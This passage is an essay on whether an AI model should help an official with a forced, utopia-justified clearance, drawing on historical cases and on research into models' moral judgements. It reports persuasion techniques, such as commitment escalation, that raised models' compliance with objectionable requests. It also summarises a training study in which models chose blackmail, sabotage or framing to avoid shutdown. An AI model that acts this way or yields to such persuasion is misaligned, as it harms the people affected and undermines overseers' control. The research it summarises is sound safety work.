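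In two invented villages of equal size, each person needs 250 kilograms of grain a year to do heavy farm work and about 108 to stay alive. Planners expect the richer village to harvest 500 kilograms per person and the poorer one 300, so they set quotas of 250 and 50. Then both harvests fall by 30%, to 350 and 210. If officials collect the full quotas, the richer village keeps 100 kilograms per person and people starve, while the poorer one keeps 160 and its people survive. Together, the villages still have enough food to keep everyone alive. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern across China's provinces, where death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

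False harvest reports made the seizures worse. If the leaders of the richer village had reported 600 kilograms per person, the quota would have risen to 350, the entire harvest. The central government, which had an obvious interest in blaming others, later blamed the famine on local officials who had exaggerated in this way. Other researchers also point to ambitious provincial leaders, a preference for feeding the cities, and promises to export grain. Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the deaths to the rigid quotas, so all these causes could have contributed.

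Officials who reported honestly also put themselves in danger. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him and began purging others with similar doubts. Popper had warned that planners with a distant goal would end up silencing their critics, and these critics had information that could have saved lives. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died.

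### Forced villages in Tanzania

Tanzania under President Julius Nyerere is a closer comparison for a well-meaning adviser, because Nyerere's government was much less brutal than Mao's. Most Tanzanians lived on scattered farms. Nyerere wanted them to live and work together in *ujamaa* villages (from a Swahili word for family ties), where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and farmers could share machinery. Few people moved voluntarily, so Nyerere made moving compulsory in 1973. Over the next three years, officials moved at least 5 million people and sometimes burned their old houses to stop them from going back.

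Officials put many of the new villages beside roads for easy access, even if the fields were far away. Farmers who had known which patch of their old land stayed wet in a dry year had to start again on soil they didn't know. Food production fell and the country had to import large amounts of grain, although drought and rising oil prices also contributed. Nyerere did keep part of his promise. Schooling and literacy spread quickly in the 1970s, and it is easier to build a school for people who live close together. But the productive collective farms that were supposed to pay for all this never appeared.

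Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, uses Tanzania and Soviet collectivisation to explain why plans to improve people's lives can do so much damage. Scott thinks a full-scale disaster requires four conditions:

1. The state simplifies society so that officials can record and control it, for example with population registers and standard village layouts.
2. Planners hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that science and technology allow them to redesign how people live.
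3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society, the network of groups and institutions through which people organise themselves, is too weak to resist.

These conditions explain how a state can impose a bad plan. Scott explains why the plan fails with the example of workers who protest by following every rule to the letter. Production almost stops, because any factory depends on shortcuts and improvisation that no rulebook covers. A planned village or city depends on the same kind of practical knowledge, which planners tend to ignore or suppress.

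Scott does not oppose planning in general. Registers and maps also make welfare payments possible, and ambitious planners who had to negotiate with organised citizens sometimes achieved real reforms. The first two conditions are therefore common and often harmless. The adviser meets the first three, with a list of households, great faith in automation and a police force, and is trying to bring about the fourth by denying the residents any appeal.

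### Sterilisation quotas in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, which let her government jail opponents and suspend civil liberties. In its 1976 population policy, the government argued that rapid population growth was keeping India poor and that it could not wait for education and economic development to bring birth rates down. The adviser says much the same about negotiating with the residents.

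Officials set sterilisation quotas, and teachers and other public employees who did not bring in enough people could lose pay. Poor people often needed a sterilisation certificate to get a loan, a licence or a plot of land. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 related deaths. As in China, officials who met their quotas were safe regardless of what happened to the people sterilised.

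Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. India's birth rate nevertheless kept falling for decades. Women had about five children on average in the mid-1970s and have about two today, and the country is far richer. Something like the promised future did arrive, but crediting the coercion would be a mistake, because most of the fall came after the drive had ended, and one of the earliest large falls was in Kerala, where unusually many girls went to school. An adviser who points to a good outcome still has to show that the harm helped to bring it about.

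The pressure also damaged other health programmes. It had started before the emergency, and California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how people who distrusted family planning workers also resisted smallpox vaccinators. The same suspicion returned years later during the polio campaign, when some Indian parents hid their sons for fear that the drops would make them impotent, according to health workers surveyed for *Understanding the role of power and its relationship to the implementation of the polio eradication initiative in India*. Officials who counted only the operations and the expected fall in births would have missed this harm.

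### Smallpox: the case where the payoff came

The adviser could find a much better precedent in the eradication of smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, the disease was killing about 2 million people a year. By the early 1970s, health workers in South Asia were searching for each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. In a 1995 study, the historian Paul Greenough described how American epidemiologists working for the WHO intimidated local health officials and coerced people into getting vaccinated during the final stages, from 1973 to 1975. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* mentions one of Greenough's cases, in which health officials went with police to a tribal person's home in Bihar in 1975.

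South Asia had its last case of smallpox in October 1975. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and it has killed nobody since 1978. If those forced vaccinations were necessary, a small number of assaults helped to save many millions of lives. A consequentialist would call that an easy choice, and many people who believe in moral constraints would find it hard to disagree.

It is not clear that force was necessary. The argument for it is that one infected family that refused vaccination could start another outbreak, so persuasion had to work almost everywhere. But *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, a historical account, describes force as the exception and credits a mixture of methods, including extensive negotiation with politicians and officials. Where campaigners used force, they planned it carefully with the police because they feared a violent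 backlash. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria, describes community participation as generally strong. It cites the epidemiologist William Foege's belief that people in Nigeria took part more because they trusted their own leaders than because vaccinators had convinced them.

Nobody can rerun the campaign without the police to find out whether force was needed to end the last outbreaks or only ended them a few weeks sooner. Greenough acknowledged that force worked in the short run, but suspected it had made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns.

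Even if it was necessary, the vaccinators knew far more than the adviser does. Their method had already eliminated smallpox from Europe and North America, so they knew it worked. They expected to finish within a few years, and they could tell from each week's count of new cases whether they were getting closer. Vaccination usually left people with a sore arm and a scar, although about one in a million died. It also protected the person who received it, whereas the residents would lose their homes and get nothing from the city.

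This makes forced vaccination more like quarantine than like the clearance plan. The family in Bihar may well have considered police in their house more than a minor harm, and the campaign's success does not prove them wrong. But a plan that includes coercion can deliver an enormous promised benefit, as this one did, and an assistant would be wrong to tell the adviser that it can't.

### New Harmony and the freedom to leave

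People have also tried to build utopias without forcing anyone to join. In 1825 Robert Owen, a rich Welsh cotton manufacturer, bought the town of New Harmony in Indiana to start a community based on cooperation and shared property. He believed it would begin a new moral world. Hundreds of people arrived within months. They argued about work, property and religion, and adopted one constitution after another. They gave up in 1827, and Owen lost most of his fortune.

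Owen's plan was as untested as the adviser's and, as a prediction, just as wrong as Mao's. But nobody starved, because unhappy adults could leave. Their departures also showed Owen within two years that the community was failing. Chinese farmers couldn't give that warning because they weren't allowed to leave their collectives, and some economists think this ban also reduced harvests. Justin Yifu Lin, whose work Meng and colleagues cite, argued that farmers worked harder in collectives they were free to leave, because slackers risked driving the others away.

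New Harmony failed, but because people were free to leave, the failure did little harm, and much of that harm fell on the man who had made the promise. The adviser could do something similar by building the first part of the city on empty land and inviting people to move in. If the housing and energy were really free, many poor people would presumably come, including some from the site.

### Have critics picked out the failures?

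An enthusiast for big plans could object that anyone can make planning look terrible by choosing a famine, a forced resettlement and a sterilisation campaign as examples. Sewers, railways and public schools also began as ambitious schemes, and few books explain why they avoided disaster. The objection is correct, within limits. Scott set out to explain failures, so his book cannot show how often such plans fail, and he could easily have missed states that met all four conditions without causing a catastrophe.

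Singapore is an awkward example for opponents of the clearance plan. From the 1960s, its government forced owners to sell land, often below the market price, and cleared villages and squatter settlements to build public housing, though many residents did not want to leave. About four in five residents now live in public flats, and few people would call the programme a failure. But the government offered new homes to most of the people it moved, and it could show them finished flats within a few years. The adviser would have a much stronger case if the clearance plan did the same.

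Critics of utopias must also explain the harm done by governments with no utopian aims. Perhaps 3 million people died in a famine in Bengal in 1943, when Britain ruled India. Meng and colleagues report that more than 60% of the roughly 70 million famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies such as Mao's China and Stalin's Soviet Union. That leaves up to 28 million deaths elsewhere. The percentage depends heavily on a single event, because if the Chinese famine killed 30 million people, it alone accounts for more than 40% of the century's total.

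So history does not show that utopian plans are always worse than ordinary politics. It does not help the adviser either, since the British Empire's letting people starve does not make the city any more likely to work. The cases are more useful as evidence of how plans fail. In China and India, officials had more to fear from missing a quota than from hurting people, and those suffering could neither refuse nor make the government listen. The clearance plan would put the province's officials and residents in a similar position.

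### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

Very few researchers have tested predictions over such long periods, so the adviser would have little evidence for replying that modern experts can predict much better than Mao's officials could. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. "Poverty will end" is also too vague, unless the adviser says how poor a person must be to count as poor and when poverty will be measured.

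*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports a proper test of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could compare the forecasts with what had happened.

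They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, so expertise helped even over decades. In forecasts about borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference too small to matter. Forecasts on both subjects became less accurate with time, but error grew two and a half times as fast for borders.

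These results are better than a sceptic might expect, but they come from only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who answered quickly. Respondents also had to give probabilities in steps of 10%, so an expert who thought something had a 4% chance could not say so. Almost two-thirds of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting whether a new kind of city will end poverty.

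Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up, so the adviser may be underestimating the chance that a later government will abandon the city.

A more recent test covered technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled and shows that both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

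Experts were too optimistic about green technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines did. Besides clever software, the adviser's city needs cheap energy and buildings, which rapid progress in AI does not guarantee. The forecasters who did best on these questions did not share a view of the distant future, so a good short-term record is not much help in deciding whose long-term promises to believe.

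### Promises of abundance through AI

The clearance plan depends on automation, and the adviser could cite eminent people's predictions about it. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. In 2024 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Bill Gates said in 2025 that within ten years people would not be needed for most things. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) quotes Gates's prediction, then argues that the effects will probably be more modest. None of the three men was proposing evictions, but a user can easily use their predictions to justify them.

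Most forecasters expect slower change. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when commercially available AI would be able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

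The adviser's city is due in about 2046. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives a 20% chance of such AI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, though these figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions. If the city needs such AI, it can be no more likely than the AI, and everything else must still go right. Such AI may well arrive sooner than these estimates suggest, since forecasters have badly underestimated AI before. While the survey was running, one model reached a level on a test of software tasks that the panel had expected only at the end of the year.

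Better AI would not necessarily make people rich, let alone end poverty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and others to forecast American economic growth. The median answer in each group was 2.5% a year. When they asked experts to imagine that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the forecast rose only to about 4%. At that rate, an economy would be about 2.2 times as large after twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. In the same scenario, economists expected the richest 10% of American households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, so even a much richer country might not provide free housing for its poor.

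Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Some economists take explosive growth seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work the paper discusses, gave it about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. An assistant should therefore not tell the adviser that abundance is impossible, but it can say that most economists who considered very rapid AI progress did not expect abundance even then.

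So far, the measured gains are small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how data centre construction has affected the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of it went on imported equipment. The gain was about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom.

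These figures measure the effect of building data centres and of higher share prices, but not productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". In July, he said he expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds only a small effect on productivity so far, and reports that most firms use AI very little or not at all.

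Optimists reply that firms need time to learn how to use a new technology, so productivity may stagnate before it takes off. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American firms are now moving from investment to what the headline calls a "harvest phase". This may be right. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and anyone who judged it by its first few years would have missed most of its value. But such a delay is a problem for an adviser who needs results by a fixed date.

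### What would make the promise credible

The adviser could begin by making a prediction that might turn out to be wrong. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has publicly bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that productivity in American businesses will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. The terms, described in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, specify which measure counts and for which quarters, so everyone will know if Brynjolfsson loses. The adviser's promise has a date, but no measure of poverty and no earlier point at which anybody would have to admit that the city was failing.

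A pilot would be better still. The province could build 500 of the promised homes on land it already owns, supply them with free energy for three years and publish the costs. Suppose that, judging by similar projects, the full city has a 5% chance of success. Suppose also that a city that was going to succeed would pass the pilot 90% of the time, and one that was going to fail would pass 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of success would be

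(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%.

That is well above the break-even chance of 10%. But if officials would lose their jobs for reporting a failure, they might announce a pass 90% of the time even when the city was going to fail. The chance of success would then stay at 5% even after a reported pass. China's harvest figures had the same defect. Someone outside the project, whom the province could not punish, would therefore have to run the test.

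The adviser would also need evidence that the city can work only if the residents leave, and that they must be forced to. A successful pilot on empty land would weaken that claim, because it would show that at least part of the city could be built elsewhere. The province could make its promise more believable by putting the money for replacement homes into an independent fund before anyone moved, and by agreeing to return the land if it missed a deadline. Such an agreement would have helped farmers at Bidadi, who spent nearly two decades under restrictions for a township that nobody built. If the province refused these terms as too risky, it would be admitting that it was less confident in the city than it expected the residents to be.

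An assistant could help the adviser design all of this. The adviser could not reasonably object that a three-year pilot was too slow, since the poor families in it would get their homes long before the city was due. But the pilot would provide almost no evidence about whether the trillion future people will exist, because five hundred comfortable homes would be almost equally likely whether civilisation was going to last a thousand years or a million.

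## Can an assistant trust its judgement when a user argues well?

Even if the province ran an honest pilot, an assistant that judged each plan on its merits would have to decide whether the results justified removing anyone. It would rely mostly on information from the adviser, who wants a particular answer, so its refusal would be only as reliable as its judgement under pressure. Researchers have tested that judgement in several ways, though mostly on models released between 2023 and 2025, which are weaker than the ones people use at the end of 2026.

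### Harm for the greater good

Psychologists long used trolley cases to find out how utilitarian people are. Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) that these cases capture only half of utilitarianism. Utilitarians care equally about everybody, however distant, and they accept harming innocent people when that would do more good. Someone can easily hold one of these views without the other.

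The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues developed, therefore measures impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could greatly help others. The other four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people as a means to a greater good for others. One of these four, which *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reprints, is close to the adviser's argument. The statement is that if a short period of political oppression is the only way to ensure people's well-being and happiness, then political oppression should be used.

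Kahane and colleagues found that beneficence (concern for strangers) and acceptance of instrumental harm (harming some people to help more) were independent among ordinary people. People with more empathy and more concern for future generations scored higher on beneficence but lower on instrumental harm, while people with mild psychopathic traits were more willing to accept the harm. The two attitudes were closely linked only among moral philosophers. The adviser wants the assistant to move from caring about 2 million strangers to accepting the eviction of 40,000. Most people who care about strangers don't make that move automatically, and there is no reason a model should.

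Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models. Models are sensitive to the order and labelling of answers, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, including some with the scale reversed. They put every statement to each model ten times in each version and averaged the answers. These are some of the results:

| Respondent | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
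|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| Yi 6B | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.12 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 | 3.15 |

Four models gave answers on instrumental harm that were too inconsistent for a meaningful score. Of the other eleven, nine accepted it less than people do, one about as much, and one, the small Yi model, more. Nine of the models also responded to 90 new statements, with similar results. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, but the claim about beneficence fits the small models much better than the large ones. GPT-4 endorsed impartial beneficence no more than ordinary people do, and Claude 3 Opus endorsed it less.

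These scores suggest that most models start out against the clearance plan. But the scale's questions describe harm in plain words, and the adviser doesn't have to. A model could firmly reject political oppression in a questionnaire and still draw up a timetable for forty lorries, because the request doesn't mention oppression.

### A different answer to the same question

A model's reluctance to cause harm may also be partly a habit of saying no. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In its first study, 285 Americans and the four models considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cases in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group cases, but in the dilemmas they preferred doing nothing even more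 than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports on a study based on everyday conflicts people described on Reddit. Asking whether it was wrong to do something, rather than wrong not to do it, changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

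An assistant with these biases might refuse the adviser for a bad reason. Answering "no" would protect the residents if the adviser asked whether to clear the site, but it would mean clearance if the adviser asked whether to abandon the city for the residents' sake. The preference for inaction could fail in the same way. Once the first families had left, the adviser could ask whether to halt the removals, and doing nothing would let them continue.

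Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training had neither. Developers had presumably rewarded answers that sounded responsible, and answering "no" often sounds responsible.

Longer reasoning may not make an assistant's judgement more trustworthy. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found that it seemed to make a model more willing to sacrifice people. They asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time. When they asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, but o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time.

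Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, and varied the wording. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" but 99% of the time when asked whether doing so was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasions, which the request for advice seems to have triggered. So the lever results don't show that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Himmelreich partly replicated the footbridge results. When the prompt described the scene in full, o3-mini approved of pushing the man 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o still never did.

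Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, even though the question and the model version stayed the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement, although the labels have no moral relevance.

A trolley question with a forced answer may be a poor guide to a long conversation about a real city, where a model can ask for details and explain itself. That is a fair reason to doubt conclusions about a model's moral theory drawn from such tests. It is less reassuring about the adviser, who can change the wording more freely than any experimenter did.

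### When models confer

The province might ask several copies of a model to discuss the plan, hoping they would catch one another's mistakes. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model rated the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for up to six rounds and tried to agree.

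In groups, all six models became more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, though GPT-4.1's change was statistically significant only in groups of three. Across all the models, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given level by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was more remote, such as flipping a switch. An assistant may see clearance by paperwork as remote, so the dilemmas alone don't show how a panel would judge it. But five of the six models also became more willing to accept instrumental harm on the Oxford scale, including its statement about political oppression.

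Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them pay more attention to consequences. The cause of the models' shift is harder to identify. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups of models became more impartial overall, but when the researchers examined the six models separately, none showed a significant rise in impartial beneficence and three showed a fall. Groups of Llama 3.3 even became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results, which is hard to describe as better weighing of costs and benefits. The researchers suggest adding a dissenting voice, which seems sensible because no member of a panel of identical copies starts out on the residents' side.

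### How far persuasion moves a model

Unlike these discussions, the conversations in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) were attempts to get a model to do something. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI had released a year earlier, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Some requests used one of seven well-known persuasion techniques, such as flattery or appeals to authority. The model complied with 72% of those requests, compared with 33% of ordinary ones.

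In a larger study from May 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations about restricted drugs, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every technique raised compliance on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

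Flattery and similar approaches had little effect, raising compliance from 19% to 26%, and one model's reasoning included the observation that the user was trying to "butter me up". Commitment had a much larger effect, raising compliance with a harder question from 47% to 83% when the model had already answered an easier, related one. The adviser could use the same technique without meaning to, by starting with harmless questions and working up to the list of households. Each answer makes the next request look like a continuation of work the assistant has already agreed to do.

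The newer models resisted better than GPT-4o mini, but the two studies used different requests and scored the answers differently, so the smaller effect is only weak evidence of progress. The 2026 study also tested each company's smaller, cheaper models, and included only drugs for which models in a pilot had sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Its compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's best model would help with a mass eviction.

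The techniques were also not arguments. An appeal to authority gives a model no new reason to think that a harmful act is right. This makes the results more worrying, because the models changed their behaviour without learning anything relevant. A moral argument at least looks relevant, and *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, October 2026) reported that models yield readily when a user presents harm as virtuous. OpenAI addresses this weakness with a rule that a user's moral arguments cannot change how a model interprets its highest rules, but this works only if the model follows the rule.

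### What training changes

Developers can try to make a model's values steadier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers put the model in invented situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned much like the adviser. One argued that its purpose was to serve American interests, that shutting it down would end that work permanently, and that the stakes were high enough to use an engineer's affair against him.

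The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and did nothing wrong. Misconduct fell surprisingly little, to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its values and why it was declining, and misconduct fell to about 3%. The model apparently learned more from the reasons than from the good behaviour alone.

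Training worked better still with examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or escaping oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This training reduced misconduct to almost nothing, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the researchers needed to get the same result from examples that resembled the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader check of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was essential, as misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

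These results support Anthropic's preference for explaining values to a model over just listing what it may not do. After the training, a model in the blackmail scenario reasoned that having a goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it". The adviser's request also resembles the advice examples, since the adviser has a decent goal and wants to escape oversight to reach it.

But Kutasov and colleagues tested how the model behaved when tempted, not whether it gave in to a user who kept arguing. A model could refuse to blackmail an engineer for its own purposes and still help an official whose plan sounded humane. Another of their experiments came closer to the adviser's case because some training prompts described why a harmful request might be acceptable. Adding these prompts and some unused software tools produced a small further improvement, but again on tests of the model's own conduct.

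They also acknowledge that their tests covered only a few kinds of misconduct, that most experiments used small or medium-sized models, and that nobody fully understands why some of the methods work. They cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. A model trained to weigh reasons might be easier for a clever user to persuade, or it might be better at seeing what is wrong with a clever argument. Deciding between these possibilities would require a different experiment, in which the user argues back.

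### Ten thousand plans

Suppose that, over time, 10,000 advisers bring the assistant plans like the clearance, each with a persuasive case, and that 1% of the plans are good, meaning they would deliver the promised city. Suppose also, generously, that training has worked well enough for the assistant to accept 90% of the good plans and only 10% of the bad ones.

| | Good plans | Bad plans |
|---|---|---|
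| Brought to the assistant | 100 | 9,900 |
| Accepted | 90 | 990 |
| Refused | 10 | 8,910 |

The assistant helps with 1,080 plans, of which 990 are bad. It misjudges good and bad plans at the same rate, but it sees so many more bad ones that they make up most of the plans it accepts. A plan that convinces it has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being good, or 8.3%. That is well above the 1% it started with, but still below the 10% at which the clearance plan breaks even.

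On the earlier figures, each failed clearance loses 200,000 life-years and each success gains 1.8 million. The 90 good plans therefore gain 162 million life-years, and the 990 bad ones lose 198 million. By judging each plan carefully, the assistant has left the world 36 million life-years worse off than if it had refused to help with any forced clearance.

This result means, oddly, that the assistant might examine the adviser's case, find no mistake, feel sure that the city will work, and still have good reason to refuse, because most of the cases that convince it are bad. The assistant has considered the argument along with the fact that it often finds bad arguments convincing, so the adviser won't be quite right to complain that it ignored the argument.

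The adviser's better objection is that the clearance plan may not be typical of the 10,000. A plan that has passed an independent pilot should be compared with others that have passed one, and perhaps 5% or 20% of those are good. At 5%, the assistant would accept 450 good plans and 950 bad ones, so an accepted plan would have a 32% chance of success. The adviser ought to respond this way, but the odds improve because of the pilot, which somebody outside the conversation can check, rather than a more eloquent account of the city.

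Nobody knows the true proportions, and the conclusion depends on them. If 1% of plans are good, the assistant does better by using its judgement than by refusing every plan, provided it accepts fewer than about 8.2% of the bad ones. If it accepted only 5% of the bad ones, it would help with 495 of them, and the net gain would be 63 million life-years. But if skilful advisers raised the share of bad plans it accepted from 10% to 15%, it would help with 1,485 of them, and the net loss would grow to 135 million life-years. People with bad plans also have the most reason to keep rewording them.

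This worry might be rather abstract for a human official, since few officials consider 10,000 clearances in a career. But a widely used assistant could receive that many similar requests, and it would apply much the same judgement to all of them. Deciding how to answer one adviser is therefore close to choosing a policy for every adviser with an equally good story.

### Ten judges and a single yes

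The adviser can also ask more than one assistant, and needs only one of them to provide a list of households. Suppose ten companies each offer an assistant, and each assistant has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful plan. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 65%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people or systems with good intentions can each take an action alone, and each has to guess whether it would do good. The one with the most optimistic guess is usually the one that acts. As the group grows, a harmful action becomes more likely even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

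"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that when any one member of a group can act alone, each should be more willing to go along with the others than its own opinion would suggest. An assistant that favours a plan could reason that most other assistants would favour it too if it were as good as it looks. If they would refuse, its own approval is probably the mistake. If ten assistants each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the plan, each would have to cut that chance to about 1% to bring the group's chance of a wrong approval down to 10%.

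The province could instead require a majority. The chance that six or more of ten independent judges wrongly approve the same plan is only about 1 in 6,800. But the judges would have to vote before they talked, because Keshmirian and colleagues found that discussion changes models' views. They would also have to be independent, and companies train their models on much of the same writing. If all ten made identical mistakes, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 10% instead of 65%, but a majority vote would be no safer than a single judge.

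One objection to this deference is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Elizabeth Heyrick might have stayed silent about the immediate abolition of slavery if she had deferred to the majority. But her pamphlet could take effect only by persuading other people, who were free to reject it, whereas cutting off a family's electricity takes effect whether or not anyone is persuaded. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a much stronger reason for an assistant to hold back from acts that others cannot easily undo than to avoid defending an unpopular idea.

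### What would show that better models can be trusted

A defender of judgement can reply that all these error rates are invented and that models are improving quickly. If an assistant accepted only 1% of bad plans and still recognised 90% of good ones, it would help with 90 good plans and 99 bad ones out of the original 10,000. An accepted plan would have a 48% chance of success, far above the break-even point. If ten such assistants independently judged the same bad plan, there would be less than a 10% chance that any of them approved it. On these numbers alone, a flat refusal would be the worse policy.

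So the reply could be right, but general progress alone doesn't establish it. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models' choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that updates did not necessarily bring a model's judgements closer to people's. People's judgements aren't always correct, but the result suggests that moral judgement need not improve along with other abilities. The adviser can also use a better model to write a better case for clearance.

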